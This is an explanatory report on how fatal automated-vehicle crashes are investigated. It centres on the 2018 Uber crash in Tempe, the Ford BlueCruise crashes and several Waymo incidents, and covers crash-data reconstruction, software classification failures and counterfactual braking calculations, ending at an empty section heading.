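# Investigating fatal automated-vehicle crashes: causes, fixes and changes to testing

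## Automated vehicles and the bodies that investigate their crashes

Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, died on 18 March 2018 after a self-driving test car hit her on North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. She was walking a bicycle across the road at about ten at night, away from any crosswalk. Hers is the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a crash with a self-driving car. The car was a Volvo XC90 sport utility vehicle, which the ride-hailing company Uber's self-driving division, Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with an experimental driving system. The system had been in control for about 19 minutes. A 44-year-old operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the operator was looking down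 towards her phone for an extended period as the car approached Herzberg.

In an automated-vehicle crash, the driver is at least partly a program. The record of what the program detected and decided is in log files that belong to the company whose product is under suspicion, and few people outside that company can read them. Several bodies in the United States investigate such crashes, for different reasons and with different powers. Their questions depend a good deal on what sort of automation was driving.

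### Driver assistance, automated driving and test vehicles

Engineers and regulators classify driving automation using a scale from SAE International, a standards body. Level 0 means no automation. A Level 1 feature either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 feature does both at once while the human driver keeps watching the road. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person in the driver's seat must take over when prompted. A Level 4 system needs no such person while it stays inside its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for). Level 5 would mean driving anywhere, in any conditions. No such vehicle exists yet, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body.

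For an investigator, the important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, so the human is still the driver, even with both hands off the wheel. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems (ADS), hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task, at least within set limits.

Ford Mustang Mach-Es in the company's hands-free BlueCruise mode hit stationary cars at more than 70 mph in San Antonio on 24 February 2024 and in Philadelphia eight days later, killing three people in total. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. BlueCruise is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, which the driver must supervise, so the investigation focused largely on where the drivers were looking, what they had drunk or taken, and whether Ford's driver-monitoring camera did enough to keep them attentive. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free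 Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that the camera did not, because a brief glance at the road was enough to reset the distraction timer. When a driverless taxi crashes, there is no driver to investigate, so investigators have to examine the software and the company that runs the taxi instead.

The Tempe car fits neither description well. The federal vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), counts a prototype as an ADS if its developer intends the mature version to be one, whether or not a safety operator is on board (*Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01*, 2025). Under that legal definition, the Uber car was an ADS. But its safety operator's task was much closer to a BlueCruise driver's, because she had to watch a system that usually worked and step in when it didn't.

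She was also in a different position from someone who has bought a Ford. She was part of a company's test programme, and the company decided how to train her, what route to send her on and whether anyone checked that she was watching. The software was unfinished and its developer expected failures. The NTSB found that the extent to which a developmental system's known limitations endanger the public depends on the safeguards around it. A test vehicle with a safety operator is therefore a third situation, in which the human supervisor is one of the developer's safety measures and an investigator has to examine her as one.

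### Who investigates, and why

The NTSB dates from 1967 and is independent of the Department of Transportation, whose agencies it often criticises. It investigates a small number of road crashes a year, usually chosen for the lessons they might offer, and issues a finding of probable cause and a set of recommendations. In the Tempe case, it found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road, and it attributed the contributing factors to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The NTSB cannot fine a company, recall a car or take a fleet off the road. After Tempe, it made recommendations to NHTSA, the state of Arizona, Uber and the association of state motor-vehicle administrators, but it could not compel any of them to comply.

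The Board also does not assign blame. Its regulations define its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no formal issues and no adverse parties", and a federal statute bars any part of its accident reports from evidence in civil suits for damages. The usual argument for the bar is that engineers and operators will speak more freely if Board conclusions based on their answers cannot be used against them in a lawsuit. The statute covers only civil actions, and litigants may still use the factual reports that individual investigators write before the Board reaches its conclusions.

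These investigations are slow. The Board adopted its Tempe report twenty months after the crash and released its Ford report more than two years after the second collision.

Unlike the NTSB, NHTSA investigates whether a vehicle or piece of equipment, including software, has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, and if so whether the maker has recalled it. A single crash matters to NHTSA mainly as a sign of what every other car with the same software might do. Its powers are stronger than the NTSB's: it can demand documents, open a defect investigation, seek civil penalties and order a recall. In 2018, however, it had no procedure for evaluating an ADS before it went on the road. The NTSB noted that NHTSA had by then published three versions of its automated-vehicle policy, none of which gave a way to evaluate such a system.

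That left the matter to the states, which decide who may test or operate automated vehicles on their roads. They have used this power very differently. California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report crashes since 2014. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits and can suspend them, as it did with the robotaxi company Cruise in October 2023. Arizona had nothing comparable in 2018. The NTSB listed insufficient oversight by the Arizona transportation department among the factors in Herzberg's death. It asked the state to require developers to submit an application that includes a plan for managing the risk of inattentive operators, and to have experts review the application before granting a permit.

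Police normally arrive first. They secure the scene and investigate whether anyone broke the law, and prosecutors then decide whether to bring charges. In the Tempe case, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. A criminal inquiry needs a person or company to hold responsible, which is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's practice of looking for causes at every level of an organisation at once.

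The company that developed the automated driving system also investigates, and it usually learns most of the answers first because it has the logs and employs the engineers who wrote the code. But it also has an interest in defending its product and may have a lawsuit to settle. Other investigators depend to some degree on what the company gives them.

These inquiries often run at the same time. On 23 January 2026, a driverless car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped cars near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA opened a defect evaluation five days later. The NTSB also began an investigation, and its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) lists the Santa Monica police and Waymo as the two parties to it.

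### The party system

The NTSB has a small staff and cannot keep an expert on every manufacturer's sensors and code, so it invites organisations whose people, products or activities were involved in an accident to join the investigation as "parties" and lend it technical specialists. These specialists work in groups under an NTSB investigator. They help to gather evidence, explain how the system works and check the factual record for mistakes. Lawyers, insurers and people with claims arising from the accident cannot take part. The Board's own staff then analyse the facts, and the Board members vote on a probable cause. The parties do not take part in the analysis or the vote, but they may submit written arguments for the findings they want.

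The case for the arrangement is strong for software, because an outsider who receives a file of object tracks and planner outputs in a company's own format may not know what many of the fields mean, and the people who do know work for the company. The objection is that a manufacturer helps to establish the facts about its own product and follows the inquiry from the inside, while the dead person's family is excluded. The rule that keeps the company out of the analysis also doesn't help investigators if an engineer leaves out a log that nobody else knows exists.

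The Board does have some leverage, because it can issue subpoenas and expel a party from an investigation. In April 2018, less than a month after the Tempe crash, it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had released information about the crash before investigators had vetted it. An expelled company loses its access to the investigation, but the Board also loses the willing help of the people who know the system best, which is presumably why it seldom expels a party.

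### The Standing General Order

These bodies can investigate only the crashes they know about, and in 2018 NHTSA had no systematic way of learning about them. Its sources of timely crash notices were "limited and generally inconsistent across manufacturers", according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. In June 2021 it used its power to demand information and ordered named companies to report crashes involving ADS or Level 2 assistance. It has amended the order three times, and the current version took effect on 16 June 2025.

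The order applies when the automation was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. The half-minute covers cases in which the system hands control back just before an impact. A company has five days from the moment it learns of a crash to report it if any of these things happened:

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment
- any vehicle in the crash hit a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user
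- an air bag deployed
- a vehicle needed towing (for ADS only)

Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. A report is still required below that amount in some cases, such as when the automated car was the only vehicle involved. Monthly reports are not required for Level 2 systems.

Two of the definitions are broad. A car can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything if its braking or steering contributed, or allegedly contributed, to someone else's collision. A company has "notice" once it hears an allegation, including one in a news story, whether or not it has checked the facts. Late or untruthful reporting can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

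The third amendment loosened the order in several ways, including dropping a one-day deadline for some crashes and adding the damage threshold. In a May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA decided to keep the order as it stands, with 106 companies on the list, and declined proposals to add mileage, near misses and independent verification of the reports. The agency reasoned that the order serves as an early warning of defects, that an investigation can supply details where needed, and that the order was never meant as a scorecard. The order, issued in April 2025, lapses after three years unless NHTSA renews it, and the agency plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

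How complete the reports are depends on the kind of car. A robotaxi company owns its vehicles, monitors them remotely and learns of a serious collision almost at once. A carmaker whose customers use Level 2 assistance may never learn that the feature was on during a crash. The NTSB found that Ford's data link does not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as air bag deployment, and concluded that NHTSA's data on Level 2 crashes is probably incomplete. The federal count of deaths with driver assistance engaged is therefore best read as a minimum. The count for ADS should be much more accurate, although NHTSA warns that some companies have filed Level 2 crashes as ADS crashes and vice versa.

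### How many people have died

Deaths in crashes with an ADS engaged are rare, and the vehicle's part in them varies so much that a single total would be misleading. Published investigations and press reports up to November 2026 show only one death in the United States, Herzberg's, in which the automated vehicle struck the victim. (The Cruise car that hit and dragged a woman in San Francisco in October 2023 did not kill her.) In at least three later fatal crashes, the automated vehicle was struck. All three vehicles were Waymos with nobody inside.

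The earliest of these happened in San Francisco in January 2025. A speeding car crashed into a line of vehicles at a traffic light and hit six of them, including the stationary Waymo, either directly or by pushing another car into them. A passenger in one of the other cars and a dog died, and the fire department told NBC Bay Area that seven people were injured. Shaban, an investigative reporter at the station, found from federal records that this was the country's first fatal collision involving a car with no one in the driver's seat.

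In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn right and yielding to a pedestrian. The rider fell into the next lane, where a passing driver hit him and drove off. Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona* (2025) reports Waymo's statement that the two impacts were less than a second apart. Waymo's filing under the Standing General Order, reposted as Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, gives its own car's speed as 8 mph and the point of contact as the rear left corner.

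The Dallas case, from August 2026, is harder to classify because the Waymo was still moving. A sport utility vehicle doing about 35 mph in a 30 mph zone hit a man who had stepped into the street and threw him some 30 feet into the Waymo's lane. *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the robotaxi had detected him from about 150 feet away, a figure that comes from Waymo, and had slowed from 24 mph to about 5 before he hit its left rear side. Police said nobody was at fault.

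None of the three appears in NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* (2026), a list last updated in April, before the Dallas crash. It includes two completed investigations, of the 2018 Tempe crash and a low-speed shuttle collision in Las Vegas in 2017, and two open ones, of the Santa Monica collision and a Waymo in Austin that passed a school bus while children were boarding. The Board's choices make sense if the aim is to learn about the software, since investigators can learn little about it from a stationary car hit from behind. As a result, the public account of crashes in which an automated vehicle is struck depends on the police and the company's own narrative.

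Four deaths are too few to give a reliable rate. By mid-2026, Waymo's cars had driven around 200 million miles without a human driver. American roads see a little over one death per 100 million vehicle miles, so average driving over that distance would result in two or three deaths. Waymo has had no fatal crash in which its car did the striking, which is encouraging, but when only two or three deaths are expected, luck alone would produce zero about one time in ten. The national average also includes rural highways, where robotaxis seldom go.

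The evidence on less serious crashes is stronger. The IIHS researchers took the reports for 2021 to 2024 and excluded incidents that an ordinary driver would not have reported to the police. They found that driverless Waymos had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places, over about 50 million miles. They could do this only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage and the Standing General Order does not require it.

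## Reconstructing a crash from recorded data

The car that hit Elaine Herzberg carried several recording devices. They belonged to different systems and covered different periods, so investigators first had to merge their data into a single timeline, with impact at time zero. Police do something similar after ordinary crashes when they measure skid marks and read a car's airbag computer. A self-driving car also has its software's log. In place of this log, investigators of a crash involving a human driver may have only the driver's own account of the last few seconds.

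### The records from Tempe

The richest source was Uber's automated driving system, which recorded data from a lidar unit (which measures distance with laser pulses), eight radars and eleven cameras, along with the software's interpretation of those data and its planned and executed actions. Uber gave investigators a dataset covering the whole trip, including about 39 minutes on public roads. At their request, Uber also supplied a playback of the sensor output and the car's movements before the crash, which the NTSB used to build its timeline.

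The car still had Volvo's control modules, which save data only around a collision. Each held between 8 and 15 seconds. Uber's logs contained most of the same measurements, so investigators could compare the two, and the figures for the car's motion agreed. This check is useful because two companies with different interests had built the recorders, so an error in Uber's speed data would have shown up as a mismatch with Volvo's.

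Investigators also learned from Volvo's data that the airbag control module tightened the driver's seat belt 1.7 seconds after the car hit Herzberg, because it registered the kind of jolting that occurs when a car runs off the road. They concluded from the timing that the jolting came from a second contact with her.

The comparison was mostly limited to the car's motion. One Volvo module logs the activity of Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking, but those features switched off whenever Uber's system took control, so the module recorded nothing about them. No Volvo device recorded how Uber's software had interpreted the person in the road.

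The operator used a tablet on the centre console to flag events for Uber's engineers. Its log shows that the system warned her 19 minutes and 25 seconds before the crash that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later and re-engaged the system ten seconds after that, which began the final automated stretch. She did not touch the tablet during that stretch, and it displayed nothing that required her to. The log conflicts with her statement to investigators that she was interacting with the tablet moments before the collision, so they checked the inward-facing camera and her phone records to find out what she had been looking at.

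Investigators also need to check video against conditions at the scene. The recordings from the forward-facing cameras make the road look much darker than investigators found it when they visited at the same hour. Herzberg becomes visible in the recordings only about two seconds before impact, her shoes first and then the wheel rims of her bicycle, so the video alone could suggest that no driver would have seen her in time. Four days after the crash, police drove the same car towards the spot at 10 pm, while an officer of about Herzberg's height stood in the road in dark clothes, holding a bicycle. The officer driving could see the one in the road from 637 feet away. The test overstates how far away a driver would normally have seen her, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. The NTSB also worked out the sight lines from the positions in the ADS log, and found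 that nothing blocked the operator's view from 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was 350 feet from Herzberg, until the crash.

The log can also be checked without a second recorder. The car was about 243 feet from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash. At the logged speed, it would have been roughly 330 feet away at 5.2 seconds, when the lidar first detected Herzberg. The lidar's stated range was "over 100 meters", or 328 feet, so it should have first detected her at about that distance. The radar, which had a range of 591 feet, had detected her slightly earlier.

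### The last ten seconds

The table shows the sequence the NTSB published. The radar produced the first classification, and the lidar produced all the later ones. "Other" was the software's label for an unknown object.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 35.1 | – | – | Car accelerates because the speed limit has risen |
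| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects Herzberg |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static | Lidar detects her; software treats her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | Label changes; no tracking history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | Label holds, so software uses history and goal |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane | History lost at each change |
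| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | Label changes; no tracking history |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Label holds |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Steering plan no longer possible; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path | Suppression ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
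| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator takes the wheel, which disengages the ADS |
| 0 | 39 | – | – | Impact |
| 0.7 after | 37 | – | – | Operator brakes |

The car's slowdown from nearly 45 mph to 39 in the speed column was for a right turn at the next junction, not for Herzberg. The software had planned it 3.6 seconds before impact, when it did not yet expect her to be in the car's path. It planned to slow for her only in the last 0.2 seconds. Because of a communication delay, it is unclear from the data whether that second slowdown had begun when the operator took the wheel.

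### Why the software did not brake

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, and the software tracked her until the crash but failed to predict her path correctly.

The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it, and from a goal that depended on the type of object. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of driving along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal. The software predicted that it would stay where it was and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

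Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's tracking history. Herzberg's label changed repeatedly, and each time the software in effect treated her as a new object. When a label lasted long enough for a short history to build up, the prediction was still wrong, because the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane would travel along it. So for nearly four seconds the software alternated between predicting that Herzberg would stand still and predicting that she would move up the road in the lane beside the car, neither of which would have brought her in front of it. Her successive positions together showed a person crossing from left to right, but the software kept discarding the earlier ones.

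The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. The NTSB wrote that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The software could still have projected the woman's path across the road from her measured speed and direction if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

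NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the factual document on Uber's software, attributes both the wrong predictions and the wrong labels to the lack of a crosswalk. That explains the predictions better than the labels. The report also describes how the software handled pedestrians away from crosswalks, so the software must have been able to label them as pedestrians. The report doesn't explain why the classifier labeled a woman pushing a bicycle as a vehicle, then an unknown object and then a bicycle.

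With 1.2 seconds left, the software finally placed her in the car's path, and its emergency rules took effect. Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity, and its jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and began what Uber called action suppression. It held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it verified the hazard and calculated another path.

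Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because of false alarms. A system still in development sometimes detects hazards that don't exist, and braking hard for them is also dangerous. Other vehicles had rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times in the previous eighteen months. False alarms may not have caused those crashes, but the crashes make the concern about sudden braking easier to understand.

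When the second was up, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it would brake as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. Police calculated that the car could have braked at an average of 0.92 times the acceleration due to gravity on that stretch of road.

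The jerk limit of 5 m/s³ also mattered, because at that rate braking takes 1.4 seconds to build from zero to the permitted maximum of 7 m/s². The software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so the car could hardly have reached that maximum in time, even without the one-second delay.

Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies, but the system did not alert her when action suppression began. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

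The ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Uber had recalibrated the sensors five days earlier, and investigators who examined the brakes, lights, steering and tyres found no defect that could have affected the car's performance. The software followed its rules, which did not allow for a person walking across the road between junctions. Fault reporting is meant to catch parts that stop working, so searching the log for error messages would not have revealed this flaw.

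### Thinner records: the two Ford crashes

Uber's test car recorded so much data partly because its engineers needed it to develop the system. Cars sold to the public record far less. In its 2026 investigation of the two fatal crashes in Ford's BlueCruise mode, the NTSB used five data sources in each car, including two telematics programmes, which send data wirelessly to the manufacturer.

| Source | What it was designed to record | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
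|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag control module | Speed, pedals and steering for 5 seconds before impact | Recorded | Recorded |
| Driver-monitoring module | Gaze for 5 seconds before impact and 1 second after, plus one image of the driver | Recorded | Recorded |
| BlueCruise module | Detected objects, warnings, braking requests and road images from 2 seconds before impact | Nothing | Recorded |
| First telematics programme | Speed, location and BlueCruise status, once a second on approved highways | Ends 5½ minutes before impact | Nothing from the trip |
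| Second telematics programme | Changes in the driver-monitoring status | Ends 6 seconds before impact | Ends 23 seconds before impact |

The missing BlueCruise data in San Antonio would have shown whether the car's sensors had detected the stationary Honda ahead. Ford suggested that a sudden loss of power had stopped the module from saving the data, but the car still had some power after the crash, because its hazard lights were flashing when police arrived. Investigators never found out why the data weren't saved.

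In Philadelphia the module worked, but it covered only the last two seconds, in which the car travelled about 210 feet. Its camera images measured 120 by 160 pixels. According to the data, the combined radar and camera system registered the stationary car 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero on a scale from 0 to 5. Automatic braking required a confidence of 5. The system also requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds. The module stores such requests but not whether the car carries them out, so it is unknown whether the warning reached the driver.

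Recorded data was also missing from the vehicles that the Fords hit. A Toyota Prius in Philadelphia had recorded nothing about the crash because its ignition was off. Investigators could not download data from the 1999 Honda in San Antonio because its airbag module was too old. They took the Honda's bulbs to a laboratory to find out whether its lights had been on. When a bulb is lit, its filament is hot and stretches if a crash jolts it. One of the Honda's filaments had stretched, so either a brake light or a parking light had been on.

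Investigators may have to reconcile different recorded times for the same crash. Pennsylvania police recorded the Philadelphia collision at 3:20 am, while the Ford's data showed 3:16. Investigators used the car's time and matched the telematics timestamps to the clock in the driver-monitoring module.

Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks afterwards, when the driver posted about it on an owners' forum that Ford staff monitor. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, from the NTSB, which a state police officer had contacted to ask about BlueCruise. One Ford telematics programme collected data on BlueCruise's performance and another on driver monitoring, but neither was meant to detect crashes. A separate feature that calls the emergency services registered the Philadelphia impact and the airbags, but not whether BlueCruise was on. Ford's systems together held the information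 needed to identify the Philadelphia crash as one involving automation, but no single system combined it.

Differences in data links also distort the federal count of crashes with driver assistance. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 such incidents to NHTSA, about 85% of the total. Ford reported 35, and nine other manufacturers reported fewer than ten each. Tesla listed telematics as the source for 83% of its reports, whereas it was the source for at most two of Ford's. Driver assistance is also common outside Tesla. A study of nine large carmakers, including Ford but not Tesla, found that 54% of their 2023 models had lane centring. The NTSB accepted that the systems may perform differently, but thought the gap in reports was too large for that to be the only explanation. A ranking of manufacturers by these reports would therefore largely reflect their ability to detect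 crashes.

No federal rule requires a car to record what its partial automation was doing. A regulation known as Part 563 specifies what an event data recorder, the part of the airbag module that stores crash data, must capture. It does not require cars to have a recorder, but nearly all new cars do. The required data include basic measurements such as speed, but nothing about automation. In December 2024 NHTSA amended the rule to require 20 seconds of data before a crash instead of 5, and ten readings a second instead of two, but it did not add automation data. The agency had planned to consider that separately but dropped the plan in 2025. Since July 2022 the European Union has required recorders in new models to capture the status of safety and accident-avoidance systems. The NTSB considers that this would in effect include partial automation.

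### The Tesla that hit a house in Texas

Recorded data can also suggest that the software did not cause a crash. On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed through the front of a house in the Katy area, near Houston, and killed 76-year-old Marta Avila. The car had Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, which raised the question of whether FSD had driven it into the building.

The NTSB released a preliminary report less than four weeks later. The driver had pressed the accelerator to 100%, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). That overrode FSD, and the car reached more than 70 mph, according to ABC13's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026). McClenagan's *Preliminary NTSB findings* (2026) reported that the results corroborated those of Harris County law enforcement.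 They also support Tesla's argument that the driver's action caused the crash, according to Reuters' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026). Avila's family has sued Tesla and the driver, and NHTSA is investigating separately.

The pedal reading is strong evidence about the final acceleration. It is a simple measurement that ordinary airbag modules also store, and understanding it doesn't require interpreting a classifier's output. It doesn't show why the driver pressed the pedal. People sometimes mistake the accelerator for the brake, and a driver may react badly to something the car has just done, so what FSD was doing in the seconds before the override still matters. A preliminary report contains early facts, and investigators determine the probable cause later. It is reasonable to conclude from the evidence so far that FSD did not command the acceleration,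 but it is too early to rule out that it played a part.

The crash may also count as a driver-assistance crash in the federal figures, because NHTSA's 30-second window includes features that the driver overrode before impact. An entry in that database is therefore weak evidence of whether the human or the software was in control at the critical moment.

### Depending on the company's data

Under the party system, the NTSB group that examined the automation in the Tempe crash consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a senior technical adviser from Volvo. Uber supplied the data summary and the playback.

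There are still good reasons to believe the Tempe timeline. It is damaging to Uber, which would have had little motive to invent it, and it fits the range of the sensors. Recorders from two companies support its account of the car's motion, and investigators could measure the visibility at the site themselves. But the classifications, the predicted paths and the explanation that action suppression was there to deal with false alarms come from Uber alone. If Uber's data had left out something the software did, Volvo's modules could not have revealed it.

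In the Ford cases, the evidence was incomplete even with the company's help. Ford retrieved and decrypted data from the BlueCruise module and, using a special tool from a supplier, from the driver-monitoring module. The NTSB found that without this help, neither its own investigators nor the police could have established that BlueCruise was on. But none of the cars' recorders stored the status of the feature that adjusts cruising speed to the speed limit, or the limit that the system had detected. The Board nevertheless named Ford's poor integration of that feature as a contributing factor in the Philadelphia crash. It based this finding on how Ford had designed the system, without a record of what the feature did that night.

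Investigators cannot always fill such gaps by subpoena. The driver in San Antonio had a second phone with an internet-based number, and the NTSB sent several subpoena requests for its records. Google, which owned the number, had provided nothing by the time the Board published its report two years after the crash.

Police in San Antonio and Philadelphia removed the airbag modules from the Fords and retrieved the data themselves. This gave investigators the speed, braking and steering in the last five seconds before each crash without needing Ford to decrypt anything. Federal rules prescribe the basic data that these recorders must contain, and the recorders had worked in both cars.

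## Working out what would have prevented the crash

To call something a cause of a crash, investigators need to know what would have happened without it. The Tempe timeline gives the order of events but doesn't show this. Uber's software reclassified Elaine Herzberg several times, delayed braking for a second and sounded its alert too late, but correcting any one of these might not have saved her.

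Investigators use counterfactual tests to work out what would have prevented a crash. They keep the same road, speeds and positions, change one thing, and work out whether the car still hits the person and how fast. Some tests run in a simulator and some on a track with a dummy, but for braking a short calculation is often enough. The result depends heavily on what the investigator changes. If the car did not brake, for example, the investigator has to choose whether it brakes gently or hard in the test, and whether it starts one second before impact or four.

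### Volvo's automatic braking

Volvo equipped the XC90 with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking (AEB), sold together as City Safety. Both were off that night so that they wouldn't interfere with Uber's system. After the crash, Volvo simulated what the two features would have done.

Volvo used the car's known position and speed to model 20 versions of Herzberg's walk, varying her pace and crossing angle. In each version she walked in a straight line at a constant speed, and Volvo assumed that the driver did nothing. The model identified her as on a collision path once she was fully inside the radar's range and the camera's view, at 50 metres. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes came on at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the 20 versions the car slowed enough for Herzberg to walk clear of it, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

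Volvo chose the 20 versions to cover a range of ways she might have walked, and the NTSB doesn't indicate how likely each one was, so the results don't show an 85% chance of missing her.

Volvo also assumed that the sensors worked ideally. At the car's speed, 50 metres is about 2.6 seconds from impact, so the modelled system recognised Herzberg and sounded the warning within roughly a tenth of a second of that point. Uber's sensors tracked her for more than five seconds, but the software never settled on a classification. The assumption matters less for the braking than for the warning, because the simulated braking began more than a second after recognition. Sensors that took a second longer to recognise her might still have triggered the brakes in time, but if the classification had kept changing, as it did in Uber's software, the car might not have braked at all.

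The three low-speed impacts seem inconsistent with the specification that the NTSB gives for City Safety. The feature could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians and cyclists at speeds up to 43 mph, and it could reduce the car's speed by at most 28 mph for a pedestrian or 30 mph for a cyclist. The car was travelling at between 43 and 44 mph when the simulated braking began. Even a 30 mph reduction would have left it at more than 13 mph, yet all three simulated impacts were below 10 mph. The NTSB doesn't explain the difference. The feature may have been better than its specification, or the simulation may have overestimated its performance.

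Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, replicated the crash on a closed course by driving a standard 2017 XC90 at the same speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Because the test used a real car, it answers part of the objection about ideal sensors, although the NTSB's summary does not give the number of runs or the impact speeds. The European New Car Assessment Programme had also tested a 2017 Volvo S90 with the same generation of equipment. That car avoided an adult pedestrian at up to 60 km/h (37 mph), several miles per hour slower than the car in Tempe.

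The NTSB concluded that a standard XC90 "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash. The evidence doesn't support a much stronger conclusion. The simulation and the track test both suggest that any impact would have been much slower, but neither proves that the car would have missed her.

### Braking in the last 1.2 seconds

Uber's system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, slightly later than Volvo's would have braked. The design of Uber's system then limited how hard and how quickly it could brake. The NTSB did not publish the impact speeds that other limits would have produced, so the author has calculated them from the speeds in the log.

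The car was doing 43.2 mph, or 19.3 m/s. Averaging the logged speeds between that moment and the impact gives a remaining distance of 22.3 metres. If braking builds up from zero at a constant jerk *j*, then after *t* seconds:

- speed: v = v₀ − ½jt²
- distance covered: x = v₀t − jt³/6

Once the braking reaches its maximum *a*, after *a/j* seconds, it stays there. If the car is then travelling at v₁ and has distance *d* left, it reaches Herzberg's position at speed *v*, where v² = v₁² − 2ad.

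With Uber's limits of 7 m/s² on deceleration and 5 m/s³ on jerk, the car covers the 22.3 metres in 1.23 seconds, before braking reaches its maximum, and slows by only 3.8 m/s. With a jerk limit of 20 m/s³, which Uber adopted after the crash, braking reaches its maximum in 0.35 seconds. By then the car has covered 6.6 metres and slowed to 18.1 m/s, and braking at 7 m/s² over the remaining 15.7 metres slows it to 10.4 m/s.

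At the police figure of 0.92 times gravity (0.92 g, or 9.0 m/s²), the stopping distance v₀²/2a is 20.7 metres.

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Time to full braking | Speed on reaching Herzberg |
|---|---|---|
| As it happened | – | 39 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk 5 m/s³ | 1.4 s (not reached) | 35 mph |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk 20 m/s³ | 0.35 s | 23 mph |
| Up to 0.92 g, jerk 20 m/s³ | 0.45 s | 16 mph |
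| 0.92 g at once | None | Stops 1.6 m short |

The stop in the last row is barely possible even in theory. At 43 mph, a car covers 1.6 metres in less than a tenth of a second, and real brakes need longer than that to build up pressure. The fourth row is more realistic for an emergency stop. The figures also start from zero braking, but the car was already slowing at about 1 m/s² for its turn. Including that lowers the 35 mph figure to about 31 mph and the 23 mph figure to about 22 mph.

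Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have helped little. It might not have helped at all, because Uber's software braked hard only when that would prevent a collision, and the car still crashes in both 7 m/s² cases. Raising the jerk limit and also letting the software brake hard to soften an impact would have made a large difference. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so the car would have had about a third as much energy at 23 mph as at 39 mph.

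A slower car also arrives later, but in the 23 mph case only by about a quarter of a second. A person walking at a normal pace moves about a foot in that time, which was probably not enough for Herzberg to get out of its way.

All these results look better in hindsight than they would have looked to Uber's engineers before the crash, because the calculation starts from the knowledge that someone was there. A rule that brakes at full force on the first sign of danger would have helped in this crash, but its false alarms might have caused others. Rerunning one crash can't show how often the rule would brake unnecessarily, so a developer also has to run it over ordinary driving and count the unnecessary stops. Uber had plenty of ordinary driving to learn from, since its fleet had covered this route about 50,000 times.

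### Uber's rerun with newer software

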